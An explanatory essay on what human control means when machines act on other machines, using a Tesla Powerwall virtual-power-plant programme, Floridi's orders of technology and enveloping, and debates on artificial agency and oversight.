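# Human control over autonomous technologies that interact with one another

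## What does human control mean when machines act on other machines?

Human control over autonomous technologies means that people can make machines serve human purposes even when the machines act on their own. People usually picture one person using one machine, such as a driver with a car or a doctor with a diagnostic program. But a growing number of machines interact mostly with other machines. Trading programs react to other trading programs' orders, and AI agents send requests to other AI agents, while people set the goals, watch, or merely depend on the result.

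Tesla's Powerwall, a home battery, is an everyday example. Customers of Pacific Power, an American utility, can enrol their Powerwalls in a "virtual power plant", a group of home batteries that a company runs together as though they were one power station. The utility calls on the batteries when the grid needs capacity. Under Tesla's terms for the programme, a call can come at any time of day or year and typically lasts five minutes, and the owner will probably get no notice of it. Tesla then charges or discharges the battery remotely. It may do so "at any time and to any level", though it promises to try to respect the preferences the owner has set in an app, and the programme never drains a battery below 10%. The owner receives up to $3,000 for joining and a smaller yearly credit afterwards.

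The owner paid for the battery, it hangs on her wall, and she agreed to this arrangement, but she does not choose any of the discharges. Whether she controls the battery depends on which kind of control is meant, since she can have some kinds without others.

### The machines

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. Most automated systems work in a loop in which they sense something, select a response, act, and sense again. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) illustrates the loop with an industrial oven, whose controller reads the temperature, compares it with a target, and runs heaters or fans to close the gap. The enrolled battery does something similar when it discharges until the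 call ends or its charge falls to the reserve.

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions for some period without a human deciding each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as the capacity of a system to use its other capacities, such as pursuing a goal, planning and learning from results, more or less without outside control. The passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the car works out how to get there. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a different definition from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that standard a battery with fixed rules has hardly any autonomy. But it still discharges at six in the evening without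 anyone in the house deciding that it should, and the absence of a human decision seems more relevant to questions of control. A machine can also gain autonomy from one party while losing it to another, as when enrolment makes the Powerwall more independent of its owner but less independent of Tesla.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to pursue a goal through several steps it chooses itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, their efficacy (how much they can change in the world), the complexity of their goals and the generality of their skills. A driverless car and a program that plays one board game therefore have quite different profiles, even if both run without human intervention.

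AI agents that interact with one another make up a multi-agent system. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, counts dealings between machines as a third kind of interaction, after those among humans and those between humans and machines, and the only one that involves no living thing. A machine-to-machine environment is a broader notion: a setting in which machines mainly receive their inputs from, and direct their actions at, other machines. The machines in it may be as simple as a battery controller. (Where one technology uses another through a further technology, the philosopher Luciano Floridi speaks of third-order technology.)

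### Having control

People who call for human control often want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities that had formed around AI agents and found that the idea appeared in all of them, but its meaning varied. Where people were deploying agents, control meant limits on what an agent could do, while in more social communities it concerned legitimacy, identity and accountability.

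A workable definition of control is the power to make an outcome fit one's purposes, including by stopping or changing the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper excludes success by luck and goals that come true whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising. Its definition also starts from what the person can achieve rather than from the machine. For example, a farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he cannot cook.

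Suppose the battery's owner wanted a little power in reserve for an outage, and enrolled because she knew of the 10% floor. She has set a goal and found a fairly dependable way to reach it, although she steers nothing. Another owner wanted a full battery and has one when the storm arrives, but only by luck.

Someone who cares about the machine itself may find this too generous, since it allows a person to be in control while somebody else works every lever. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, gives a more detailed inventory. Control over a thing involves, on his account:

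- whether the thing follows one's wishes or instructions;
- whether one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely and how often;
- whether one can change it or stop it.

A person can have more or less of each aspect of control, and different people may hold different aspects. Nyholm adds that control can be indirect, as when a passenger tells a chauffeur where to turn. It can also be more or less robust. For example, a skilled driver can keep control in bad weather, when a poor driver would lose it. In the battery programme, Tesla has most of the power to intervene. The owner can monitor past events through the app, and she can withdraw from the programme.

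### In, on and out of the loop

A person is commonly said to be in the loop when she approves each action, on the loop when she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when she does neither. These spatial terms are vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. Under this test, she is in the loop if no action can follow without her, and on the loop if the action goes ahead by default but she could have prevented or altered it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

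On a well-known scale of automation, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it proceeds unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Moving up one level therefore means that the computer acts even when the human does not respond.

The answer also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. When the car brakes in an emergency, she is briefly out of the loop because she has no time to correct it. The battery's owner also has different roles in different processes. She is in the loop for enrolment, because nothing happens until she accepts the terms, but she is normally out of the loop for each discharge. Tesla's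 terms mention an opt-out from events "as applicable". Where that exists, she is formally on the loop, but she has little time to use it when a five-minute event starts without notice.

### Causing, stopping, overseeing and being responsible

Something causes an action, in the weak sense that matters here, if the action would not have happened without it. The owner's enrolment and the utility's call are both causes of every later discharge. A person can cause an action while having almost no control over it. Baum and Laux point out that a human who must click "approve" for each decision, but does so without any real judgement, helps cause every decision without overseeing any of them.

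The ability to stop an action is separate, because someone who had no part in starting a process may still be able to cut the power. How quickly they can stop it also matters, though people tend to overlook this. Under Tesla's general terms, an owner can leave at any time and for any reason, and her withdrawal takes effect within five days of the company processing her request. She can therefore prevent later discharges, but probably can't stop one already under way. The utility's own programme has different rules on termination.

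Oversight means monitoring a system with the ability to question, correct or stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign the role, train people for it and give them what they need to notice problems and act on them. Several people may share the work. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI program's report on one patient while a developer watches for a slow decline in the program's accuracy across many. Scrolling through last month's events on a phone keeps an owner informed but falls well short of oversight.

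Oversight is only one way to exercise control. Whoever set the battery's reserve at 10% shaped every discharge in the programme without needing to watch any of them. An overseer may do her job well and still have little say over the purposes the system serves.

Responsibility concerns who should answer for an outcome, whether by explaining it, taking the blame or paying for the damage. Tesla's terms exclude its liability for losses from the programme, including when a battery has less charge than usual during a power cut, and a dissatisfied owner's only remedy is to leave. Such a contract can shift a financial burden, but it does not shift the power to prevent the loss or settle who is morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which oversight arrangements give people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do so. Philosophers and lawyers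 who speak of "meaningful" human control want, among other things, to keep responsibility together with the power to prevent harm.

### Levels and phases

People can control a single action, a single machine, or the rules under which machines interact. For the battery, the action is one five-minute discharge, and the machine is the Powerwall with its settings and enrolment. The rules are those the programme sets on when the utility may call on the battery, how low the charge may go and what the owner receives.

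Control at one level does not guarantee control at another. Chin and colleagues observe that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, and that one party may be in control of a situation in which another is not. In their example, a delivery company sets its fleet's routes and schedules while each driver handles the truck. The company can reliably deliver parcels without driving the trucks itself. Conversely, a battery owner who could override every discharge would still have no say in how often the utility calls on the battery, or in what the other batteries do at the same moment.

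People can control a machine before it operates, by setting limits and permissions; during operation, by approving or interrupting its actions; or after operation, by reviewing what happened and changing what happens next. Baum and Laux call the corrective forms of control at these three stages anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. A check counts as control during operation if it can still change decisions before they take effect, as when a company holds back a week of automated decisions until someone has reviewed the batch. A driver cannot intervene in the half-second when emergency braking matters, but she may be able to control it beforehand by adjusting the sensitivity of the brakes.

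Human control after the fact suits actions that people can repair or that recur often. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve later answers but not the ones students have already read. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sets the limit at irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider, making a payment or altering a live database. If an error in such an action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, later review is not enough, and someone must be able to intervene at the time, for instance through a confirmation prompt.

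Levels and phases together give nine places in which to look for control. Under the Pacific Power programme, on Tesla's terms, they look roughly like this:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One discharge** | The programme reserves 10% of the charge | Tesla commands it; the owner can decline only where an opt-out applies | The owner can see it in the event history |
| **The battery** | The owner decides whether to enrol it | Tesla operates it during events; it works normally between them | The owner can withdraw it |
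| **The rules** | Tesla and the utility write them; the owner accepts or stays out | The existing rules govern each call | The utility can change the payments on three days' notice, and Tesla can change its terms on five |

The owner's power is mostly in the middle row, where she decides whether her machine joins and whether it leaves. She has very little say in what it does while it takes part, and if she dislikes a rule, her only option is to withdraw the machine.

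Small changes to a contract can shift these powers without changing the hardware. In a similar programme with Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, Tesla lets owners set the reserve that the battery keeps during events, which gives them more control beforehand. Owners may also have to pay to withdraw. AGL's *about virtual power plant*, an Australian energy retailer's page for prospective members, warns customers who bought a battery at a discount that they may owe an exit fee if they leave within five years. The ACT Government's *Virtual power plants*, official advice for households in the Australian Capital Territory, tells people to find out how much control they will have over the battery before they sign. A household that follows this advice would do well to ask separately about control over the discharge, the battery and the rules, because control over one does not guarantee control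 over the others.

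## How does Floridi describe humans once technologies use other technologies?

When Tesla's servers discharge a home battery into the grid, one technology acts on another through a third, and the battery's owner is not involved. Floridi first set out his account of how people came to have no part in such arrangements in a five-page editor's letter, *Technology’s In-Betweeness* (2013), then reworked it for a book for general readers, *The Fourth Revolution* (2014).

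Floridi begins by observing that a technology always stands between two things, which he calls its in-betweenness. A hat, for example, stands between a person and the sun. The person is the user. The thing on the other side, which invites or enables the use, has no standard name, so Floridi borrowed the word "affordance" for it in the article. In the book he replaced this with "prompter", because a hat affords protection from the sun, and it is odd to call the sun an affordance for the hat. The sun prompts people to wear hats, much as a screw prompts someone to fetch a screwdriver.

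### The three schemes

A first-order technology stands between a human and nature, as an axe does between a woodcutter and wood, or a saddle between a rider and a horse. First-order technologies can be complex. Floridi counts an assault rifle as one because it stands between its user and a human target, so "nature" here includes human beings. Many other animals also make first-order technologies, such as modified sticks for foraging.

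A second-order technology stands between a human and another technology. A screwdriver is between a person and a screw, and the screw is between the screwdriver and two pieces of wood. Keys go with locks in the same way, and cars with roads. Floridi associates this scheme with specialisation and with the mechanical world of the Industrial Revolution, in which engines supplied energy to other machines. People are still the users and remain in the loop, but they have already lost some freedom because each part commits them to the others. In his example of the floppy disc, a far better disc was pointless while millions of existing drives could not read it, and eventually it was easier to replace the whole system than to keep improving one part.

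A third-order technology stands between two other technologies. The clearest example in the book is the modem, which connects one person's computer to another's over a telephone line. Floridi also mentions heating systems that adjust themselves to a household's habits, and barcodes, which are not meant for people to read. Barcodes are a small example of what he elsewhere calls enveloping, or reshaping an environment so that machines can work in it. In high-frequency trading, programs scan many marketplaces at once, send millions of orders a second and adapt their strategies within milliseconds. He wrote that such trading made up three-quarters of US share trading volume at the time.

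In this last scheme, a machine has taken the user's place. According to Floridi, people are then at most on the loop, and otherwise out of it, as beneficiaries or consumers who may not even know that the technology exists. In trading, speed alone would keep them out, since only fast computers can keep up. The book illustrates the move from in the loop to on the loop by comparing a pilot who flies a drone with stick and throttle to an operator who directs one with a mouse and keyboard. The example is not very clean, because if the drone goes nowhere until the operator clicks, she is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, though she has less to do.

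Floridi points out that people often act as connectors between machines that cannot yet communicate. They operate the pump at the petrol station, turn the steering wheel as the satnav instructs, and carry groceries from the supermarket to the refrigerator. Third-order technologies also remove these "cumbersome human in-betweeners". Floridi imagines a car that checks its owner's electronic diary and reminds her, through the television, to buy petrol before a long drive, though she would still have to go and get it.

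### What people can see and reach

The book's account of interfaces bears more directly on control than the three schemes do. Floridi says every technology has a user's interface, which faces the user, and a protocol, which faces the prompter. On an axe, the grip is the interface, and the handle and blade, which carry the force of the blow to the wood, are the protocol. The woodcutter can reach both and can sharpen the blade herself. A driver handles the gear stick and clutch pedal but rarely needs to know how the engine connects to the rest of the car. When two computers connect through modems, they settle the terms of the exchange automatically, a process called handshaking, and their owners normally see neither the interface nor the protocol.

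As people move from axes to modems, the ability to understand and repair the technology passes from users to specialists. Floridi expects specialists to become more powerful as everyone relies more on higher-order technologies. In Nyholm's inventory of control, ordinary users lose most of their ability to understand, monitor and change the technology. They may keep the ability to stop it, since someone who doesn't understand how modems establish a connection can still unplug one.

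### Hyperhistory

Floridi thinks technologies that use other technologies belong to a new stage of human life, which he calls hyperhistory. In prehistory, people had no technology for recording information. In history, they record and transmit it but depend more on other kinds of technology, such as those that supply food and energy. In hyperhistory, machines also process information, increasingly on their own, and human welfare depends on this processing.

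The three stages are ways of living rather than periods, so they can exist side by side. The Sumerian city of Ur had a large bureaucracy and left behind many clay tablets, mainly inventories and business records. But it depended more on agriculture than on its tablets, so it counts as historical rather than hyperhistorical. Floridi distinguishes the stages by noting that a cyberattack can threaten only a hyperhistorical society.

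In terms of in-betweenness, Floridi describes hyperhistory as the stage at which development, innovation and welfare require technologies that use other technologies. He goes further, claiming that hyperhistory "can in principle be human-independent". He argues that nobody can imagine a world of mechanical engines that keeps working once the last human has left the earth, but people can already conceive of a fully automated computational system that needs no human interaction to exist and grow. He cites projects for self-assembling 3D printers that would use lunar resources to build a colony on the Moon.

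This claim is about what people can conceive, and it is weaker than it sounds. A system that could do without humans in principle may need many of them in practice to keep power stations running and mend cables, and in the book a specialist still has to come when something goes wrong. The claim also fits awkwardly with hyperhistory, a stage defined by what human welfare depends on, because without humans there is no human welfare to depend on anything. The machinery might be independent of people. But in the book's version a hyperhistorical *society* can be human-independent, which makes the problem harder to ignore.

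### Life outside the loop

If technology always stands between things, and machines now fill all three places, how does technology relate to the people who benefit from it? Floridi considers two replies. One is that the question no longer matters, because all the in-betweenness has moved inside the machinery and now concerns only the technologies. He calls this process internalisation. This reply is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about control, since Floridi himself says that internalisation is a source of the concern that information technologies will end up controlling human life.

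Floridi's other reply is that when machines close the loop among themselves, they create a new space outside it, such as cyberspace. The loop makes this space possible and sustains it, but people live in the space, not in the loop. He probably cares more about this reply, since he singles out this "new externality" in the article's abstract.

Floridi compares a society whose technologies use other technologies to a large house in which some areas, such as kitchens and separate staircases, were only for servants or slaves, so that the house ran properly while their work stayed out of sight. In the book, he also gives the examples of the television series *Downton Abbey* and the Renaissance house whose owners lived on an upper "noble floor", unaware of what went on below. Such spaces have existed before, but Floridi thinks the whole of society is now moving upstairs at an unprecedented scale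 and pace.

The comparison conveys the comfort of this life better than the control people have over it. The family in such a house could ring a bell, change the menu or dismiss the cook, but guests eating the same dinner could not. People outside the loop could be in either position, so knowing that they are outside it does not tell us whether they have the family's control. The owner of the enrolled battery is somewhere between the family and the guests, since she can at least withdraw it.

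Floridi also quotes Aristotle's view of slaves as living tools, and remarks that using such "tools" could put their masters off the loop. But those masters owned the people who did the work, so someone can be outside the loop and still have a terrible amount of control over what happens in it.

### Dependence and control

Towards the end of the article, Floridi suggests that hyperhistory may be the time when people depend on their technologies but their technologies do not depend on them. In the book, he compares unnoticed computing to the oxygen people breathe, which is invisible and vital. Since people depend on oxygen without being controlled by it, the dependence he describes does not by itself imply a loss of control.

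Control, by contrast, requires somebody with purposes. Suppose an automatic barrier keeps a driver in a car park until she pays. She does not depend on the barrier, and would be better off without it, but the operator of the car park controls when she leaves. To say that the technology controls her would be to leave out the operator. (An AI agent that pursues a goal is a less clear case.)

A machine that can run without people may still be under their control. A thermostat can manage the heating all winter without anyone touching it, but its owner can turn it off whenever she likes.

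Even so, dependence makes control harder to use. A hospital may be entitled to shut down a computer network and have staff who know how, but if the wards cannot function without the network, the hospital will tolerate many problems before doing so. Dependence also gives power to whoever runs the system, who can threaten to withdraw it or change its terms. The worry that technologies control human life is more plausible in this form, where some people use a technology to gain power over others who depend on it.

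### One device, several orders

Floridi accepts that a device's order depends on its context. A clock is first-order between a person and her time, second-order between her and a pressure cooker, and third-order between a computer and a scheduled task. A pair of scissors can stand between a person and the stem of a rose, between a person and a piece of paper, or between a factory robot and a piece of cloth. He thinks the distinction still holds but has to be used carefully.

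That seems right, though it takes more care than Floridi suggests. During a power cut, a home battery stands between the household and its refrigerator, which makes it second-order. The next day, during an event in the virtual power plant, the same battery stands between Tesla's servers and the grid, which makes it third-order. The classification applies to a use of a device, so it would make little sense to count the third-order devices in a country or to pass a law about them as a class.

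Even a single use of technology can have more than one order, depending on how one describes it. When a high-frequency program makes a trade, one can describe a trader using the program to deal with an exchange's computers (human–technology–technology), or the program using a network to deal with those computers (technology–technology–technology). Both descriptions are true of the same trade, but the trader is the user in the first and absent from the second.

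So the scheme alone does not show that people are out of the loop. To find out, one has to pick a decision and ask whether a human makes it. No human chooses the individual order, but somebody chose to run the program and set its limits, and can presumably withdraw it.

### Chains and loops

Floridi holds that his classification is complete. A chain of technologies can be as long as one likes, but there is no fourth order, because any chain reduces to a series of triples, each of which is first-, second- or third-order. For example, suppose a person uses a phone to reach a server, which instructs a heating controller, which fires a boiler. These five members make three overlapping triples:

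- person–phone–server, which is second-order;
- phone–server–controller, which is third-order;
- server–controller–boiler, which is also third-order.

In an endnote to the book, Floridi compares this to language. Any series of languages about languages breaks down into pairs of a language and a language about it, and he thinks the pairs are enough to explain the interaction. He applies this even to someone explaining in English how to translate a French sentence into Italian, which might seem to need a language about a language about a language.

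This way of sorting technologies nearly works, but it leaves out the scheme technology–technology–nature. If one adds the air that the boiler warms, for example, the last triple is controller–boiler–air, which fits none of the three schemes. A robot that uses a blade to cut down a thistle is another example. Since "nature" can include people, the missing scheme also covers machines that use other machines on human beings, like the payment system that keeps the driver behind the barrier. People who fear that machines will control them presumably have such cases in mind. The definition has to change to cover these cases, but it only needs to count a technology as third-order whenever its user is a machine.

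Floridi says that information technologies "close the loop" when they interact with one another without a human user. This includes a scanner that passes a barcode's number to a till, even though the till does not act back on the scanner. In a stricter sense, a loop is closed only when the last machine acts back on the first, as when trading programs react to prices that their own trades have moved.

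In an invented example, two shops sell the same book on one website, and each uses a program to set its price. Program A sets its price 1% below program B's, and program B sets its price 3% above program A's. Each full round of adjustments multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.03, or about 1.02, so they rise by roughly 2% a round and double after 36 rounds. If program B charged only 0.5% more than program A, the factor would be 0.99 × 1.005, or about 0.995, and the prices would slowly fall.

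Both versions have the same third-order triples, A–website–B and B–website–A, whether the book becomes absurdly expensive or almost free. The versions differ in the factor for the full round, known as the loop gain, which depends on both programs.

Floridi could fairly reply that he was classifying technologies, not forecasting prices, and that anyone who knows both rules can work out the result. But the calculation requires the two percentages and the fact that B's price feeds back into A's, and a label such as "third-order" includes neither. The comparison with language doesn't help much either, because explaining a French sentence in English leaves the French unchanged, whereas each program's price changes the other's.

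### Invisible by design

Floridi describes where people stand when technologies use other technologies, but not where they ought to stand. His article ends with the advice that "We should be thinking more carefully about what we are doing", without saying what the thinking should lead to. In the book's chapter on the subject, he grants that "Being out of the loop could mean being out of control", but leaves the politics of this for later. He also sketches two extreme attitudes, neither of which he takes seriously. One is that technology cuts people off from everything natural and authentic; the other is that more distance from the world simply brings more freedom, control and choice. Neither the article nor the chapter specifies who should be able to stop a third-order system, or how quickly.

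Floridi argues that in a good third-order technology, both the user's interface and the protocol should become functionally invisible to people. This recommendation is in tension with the worry about control. Invisibility is sensible for a router, which hardly anyone wants to think about, but a person who may need to stop a machine has to know that it is there and roughly what it is doing. Floridi recognises that invisibility makes it more pressing to ask how such technologies relate to people, but he keeps the recommendation.

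Floridi's remarks on washing machines show that when a machine takes over a check from people, they can lose the chance to notice other problems. He treats the window in the door of a front-loading machine as a leftover from when people needed to check for water before opening it, since the door now stays locked whenever opening it would be unsafe. However, the window also lets people notice a red sock among the white shirts, which the lock can't detect.

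## Do machines adapt to people, or people to machines?

A washing machine can clean socks and shirts without telling them apart because it washes them in a sealed drum with water and detergent. People adapt to the machine by sorting the laundry by colour, emptying the pockets and buying fewer clothes that need washing by hand. Floridi thinks many successful machines work because people arrange the surroundings to suit them, and that people may then have to adapt to those surroundings themselves. He calls the arranging "enveloping", and it belongs to a broader account of people and machines as things that exchange information.

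### People as informational organisms

Floridi calls the environment of information, together with the agents and processes in it, the infosphere. People live in it as "inforgs", short for informational organisms. In the interview *Colloquy with Luciano Floridi on the anthropological effects of the digital revolution* (2021), he says the information people absorb and exchange can make them healthy or sick, happy or unhappy. This information includes gossip, caresses and graffiti as well as WhatsApp messages. He thinks viewing humans as information is especially useful today, though he doesn't believe they are only information.

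Floridi (2019), in *Marketing as Control of Human Interfaces and Its Political Exploitation*, calls a way of looking at something a "level of abstraction" and compares it to an interface that shows some aspects of a thing and hides others. A buyer, an architect and a plumber look at the same house at different levels. Each of their descriptions is better or worse for a given purpose, and none is the one true description.

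This helps with a difficulty in Floridi's account of third-order technology, where the same share trade has a human user under one description and none under another. A description that omits the trader may be useful to an engineer tracing a network fault, but it is a poor choice for finding out who could have stopped the trade.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to define an agent. At the chosen level, it must have:

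- interactivity, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A heating controller that is either on or off can be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which makes it an agent to a tenant who sees only what it does. It is interactive if it switches on when the room falls below 18 degrees, and autonomous if its own timer also switches it on at six every morning. It is adaptable if it starts to switch on below 20 degrees instead after the tenant has turned the heating up every evening for a few weeks.

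Leaving out the timer, suppose the tenant observes a state *s* and an input *x*, and works out a rule *f* that gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *x*). When the controller learns, *f* changes. But the engineer who wrote the program can also observe the stored number *p*, the temperature at which the heating comes on. For her, the state is the pair (*s*, *p*), and a rule *F*(*s*, *p*, *x*) gives the next pair. Since *F* never changes, at her level the controller is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

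"Autonomy" also has a narrower meaning here than in "autonomous system". A home battery that discharges only when Tesla sends a command is not autonomous by this test.

Floridi and Sanders define moral agents without mentioning minds. They set a threshold on what someone can observe at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For a program that prices bottled water after a flood, the threshold might be a maximum price. They treat responsibility separately, so calling the program evil would not excuse the people who run it.

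In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi later applied a similar idea to language models. *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes his thesis as "We have liberated agency from intelligence". He told Public Seminar in 2025 that someone who finds clean dishes in his house can't tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them. He also imagines an AI system assembling a million-piece puzzle on a transparent screen. A person on one side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape, but on the other side all the pieces are white, and the machine matches them by shape alone. Moritz College of Law's lecture announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, appears to be the most recent statement of the thesis. It describes a "decoupling of successful agency from intelligence" and proposes asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether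 they really think.

That change of question seems sensible when the concern is control. A bank's customers have more reason to ask whether a program can empty their accounts than whether it understands money. The 2023 editorial also anticipates AI systems that fit together like Lego, with language models connecting them. Carrigan, a sociologist, finds this "confederated AI" thought-provoking but rejects the slogan about liberated agency, partly because ChatGPT is not a free-standing system.

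### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, makes a similar objection in more detail. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches food, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The tentacle meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but nobody can make sense of what it does without referring to the whole octopus, so it would be odd to call it an agent. Figà-Talamanca thinks the same is true of an AI system, whose behaviour makes sense only in relation to the people who use it or the wider arrangement around it. He prefers to call such systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". They are contested because it can be hard to say whose action it is when, for example, a car changes its route without telling the driver.

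The analogy works best for one machine with one owner, like a tentacle that belongs to a single octopus. But when two firms' trading programs react to each other, there may be no larger entity whose purposes explain the result.

Other critics object to the choice of level or to the whole approach. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* separates the user's view from the designer's, much as the heating example does. It argues that if an agent runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify, the designer's view shows that the agent is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Wong (2025) objects that writers on the subject, including Floridi in 2023, assume that artificial systems can act. This criticism is less fair to the 2004 paper, which at least gives criteria that can be disputed.

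People who need to control a machine do not have to settle all of this dispute. Whether or not the heating controller is an agent, the tenant needs to know that its behaviour may change, and the engineer needs to know that she can fix *p*.

### The box around the machine

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, extends the term to surroundings that people adapt to machines. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed box. A humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would have a much harder job. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines it scrubbing his new non-stick pan with an abrasive brush and mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. A car factory is a larger envelope. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, points out that people build artificial environments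 around industrial robots rather than releasing them into the world to build cars.

Enveloping now extends well beyond factories, because sensors, tags and online records make more of the world readable to machines. In financial markets, according to Floridi, all the relevant data may be machine-readable, and programs can decide and act on them in fractions of a second. This environment suits trading programs, and a person who wants to compete at that speed has to use one.

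Floridi asks whether technologies will "force us to adjust to them" because nothing else works as well, or at all. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a shop spends £300 a week on handling cash, and earns £2 from each visit by a customer who would go elsewhere if she couldn't pay in cash. The till pays for itself if there are at least 150 such visits a week. Customers gradually switch to cards for convenience, and when these visits fall to 149 a week, the shop closes the till. The remaining cash customers have to change how they pay or where they shop, although their preferences haven't changed.

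Roads could change in a similar way. In the complete envelope for driverless cars that Robbins describes, road signs and markings would send signals to the cars, and the road would be closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers because they are too unpredictable. As money went into these roads, people who couldn't afford a driverless car would be left with crumbling roads.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets among pedestrians and cyclists, so cars have needed less of an envelope than this, though the taxis typically still keep to areas that the operator has mapped in detail. AI agents are a harder case for Floridi. In the 2016 article, he wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book a holiday for itself with his credit card. That is still true of the vacuum cleaner, but an AI agent with a browser and a card number can book a holiday on a website designed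 for human customers, and in this case the machine has done much of the adapting.

Floridi could reply that a travel website already suits machines, since everything on it is digital. The same agent could not book a room at a guesthouse that keeps its bookings in a paper diary. That is reasonable, but enveloping explains less of the agent's success than of the dishwasher's.

### People as keypads

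An environment built for machines may still need people in particular places. In the 2019 article, Floridi describes people as interfaces between an agent with a goal and a resource to which they give access. Social media companies use people to get their personal data, businesses use them to get their money, and politicians use them to get their attention, consent and votes. The agent can also be artificial, such as a fitness app that uses Alice, its user, to reach a target of 10,000 steps a day. The app may also be a commercial product that uses her to get data or a high rating.

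This is compatible with Floridi's earlier claim that technologies remove the humans who connect machines, though the two seem to conflict. A machine can replace a person who merely carries information from one device to another, but it can't replace Alice when *her* consent or *her* vote is needed. Whoever wants these has to get them from her.

Floridi says people treated this way become like keypad locks, which open for anyone who enters the right code. He thinks this explains why exposing falsehoods made so little difference to the campaigns for Trump and Brexit. A message, like a code, either works or fails, and it makes no sense to ask whether a code is true. A campaign can even send contradictory messages to two people, just as two locks can have different codes.

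The roles can change, since Alice also uses the social network as an interface to its services. Floridi's moral objection, drawn from Kant, is to treating people *simply* as interfaces. He thinks this is wrong even when the aim is to make them healthier or better educated.

The comparison with keypads goes too far, because people can become suspicious and learn to refuse. Even so, it shows a weakness in human approval as a means of control. If a company can keep adjusting the wording and position of an "accept" button until almost everyone clicks it, a customer who has to click it is in the loop, but her click is weak evidence that she controls what follows.

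### Changing what people want

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to match the available means. This differs from the case of a customer who clicks "accept" but may still wish she had a better choice, because in reverse adaptation the wish itself changes.

One of his examples is the American college entrance test, which was meant to measure education but was changing it. Because a computer scored the test, it could measure only what students could show by pencilling in squares in four hours. Many high-school seniors spent much of their time practising for it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require it.

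Winner thinks large technical systems can also reshape the ends they are supposed to serve. Such a system depends on suppliers, customers and other outsiders who might disrupt it, so it tends to bring them under its control, for instance by buying a supplier or signing long contracts. Its purposes also come from outside, and voters or customers may change them, so the next step is to influence those purposes too. After NASA, the American space agency, achieved its goal of flying men to the Moon, it proposed new missions. Winner says the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up the team.

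Winner writes as though the system itself had wishes, which makes it hard to see who is acting. He does say that he means large organisations full of people who think and act, and that nobody claims technology has become entirely separate from human motives. In NASA's case, the people who wanted new missions presumably included its managers, whom one could name and question.

Enveloping changes people's surroundings, whereas reverse adaptation changes what they want. When the shop closes its cash till, a customer who prefers cash knows what she has lost. If she later comes to think the whole point of shopping is to finish quickly, she no longer regards the closure as a loss.

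Defining control as making outcomes fit one's purposes is awkward here, because people can also improve the fit by changing their purposes. Someone who has learned to want only what a machine delivers would have plenty of control by that definition. But it would be too strict to say that she loses control whenever a technology changes her mind, since people also discover new pleasures that way. It probably matters whether she can still find out about the alternatives and choose them.

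### Envelopes as a safety measure

Robbins uses enveloping to protect people, whereas the discussion so far has made it look harmful to them. Floridi says that machines succeed inside envelopes, and Robbins adds that they are *acceptable* only inside envelopes. He offers this as an alternative to requiring that algorithms explain their decisions, which many of the most useful ones can't do.

Robbins says that to put an envelope around a machine, people need to know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A program that classifies moles, for example, is trained on pictures of moles, takes a picture of a mole as input, and outputs whether the mole is malignant. Nobody knows how it reaches its answer, but Robbins thinks this doesn't matter if it does better than dermatologists. In some cases, a good boundary is enough even when people know almost nothing else about the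 machine. A machine whose outputs are spinning blades and swinging hammers belongs in a protected arena, as in the television programme *Robot Wars*.

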